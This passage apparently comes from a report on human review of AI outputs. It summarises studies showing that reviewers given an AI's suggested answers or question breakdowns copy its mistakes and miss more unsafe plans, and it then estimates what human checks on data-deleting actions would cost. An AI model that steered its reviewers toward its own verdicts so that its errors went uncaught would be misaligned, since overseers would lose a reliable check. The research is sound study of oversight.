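Giving reviewers an AI assistant to help them can lead them to repeat its mistakes. Shi and colleagues showed some reviewers Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, with a short reason for each. On the items that Sonnet alone got wrong, the reviewers' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On those it got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but they became much less useful as a check on Sonnet.

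Another form of help, in which Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and usually filled in its own answers, had a similar effect. It raised the reviewers' overall accuracy to 64.5%, but on the questions that Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this drop. Reviewers with either form of help were also worse at recognising detailed unsafe plans. They judged 81.2% of these plans correctly with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's divided questions, compared with 89.7% without help. The researchers did not assign people to these conditions at random, so differences between the groups may account for some of these results.

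Xu and colleagues found the same weakness on questions where the AI was unsure. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestion was right but did not improve significantly where it was wrong. Dividing a question into parts helped people with long documents and factual searches but not with detecting deception, perhaps because the parts were about what was said in a conversation rather than whether someone was lying.

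*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found that people checking facts in AI output relied too heavily on an assistant that displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They judged better when to trust it if it showed them only search results and evidence. Choosing between human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence also worked better than using either alone, but the two later studies, which Jain also led, mostly failed to reproduce this result on a wider range of tasks.

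When an AI gives reviewers evidence instead of a verdict, they can reach their own conclusion and are less likely to adopt the AI's. This helps protect them from unhelpful guidance, much as giving a model an optional hint instead of a required procedure helps protect the model.

In the calculations above, the reviewer's answer replaces the AI's, so a mistaken objection produces a wrong answer. A mistaken objection does much less harm if it only delays an action until someone else has looked at it. Suppose the invented company has a person check the 100 actions a month that could delete data, and that this person catches 37% of the disastrous ones and wrongly objects to 24% of the rest, roughly the rates for unaided reviewers in Shi and colleagues' experiment. The company would save about $14,800 a month and spend about $480 on false alarms, plus the reviewer's time. If the same person had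 to check all 10,000 actions, false alarms alone would cost about $48,000 a month.
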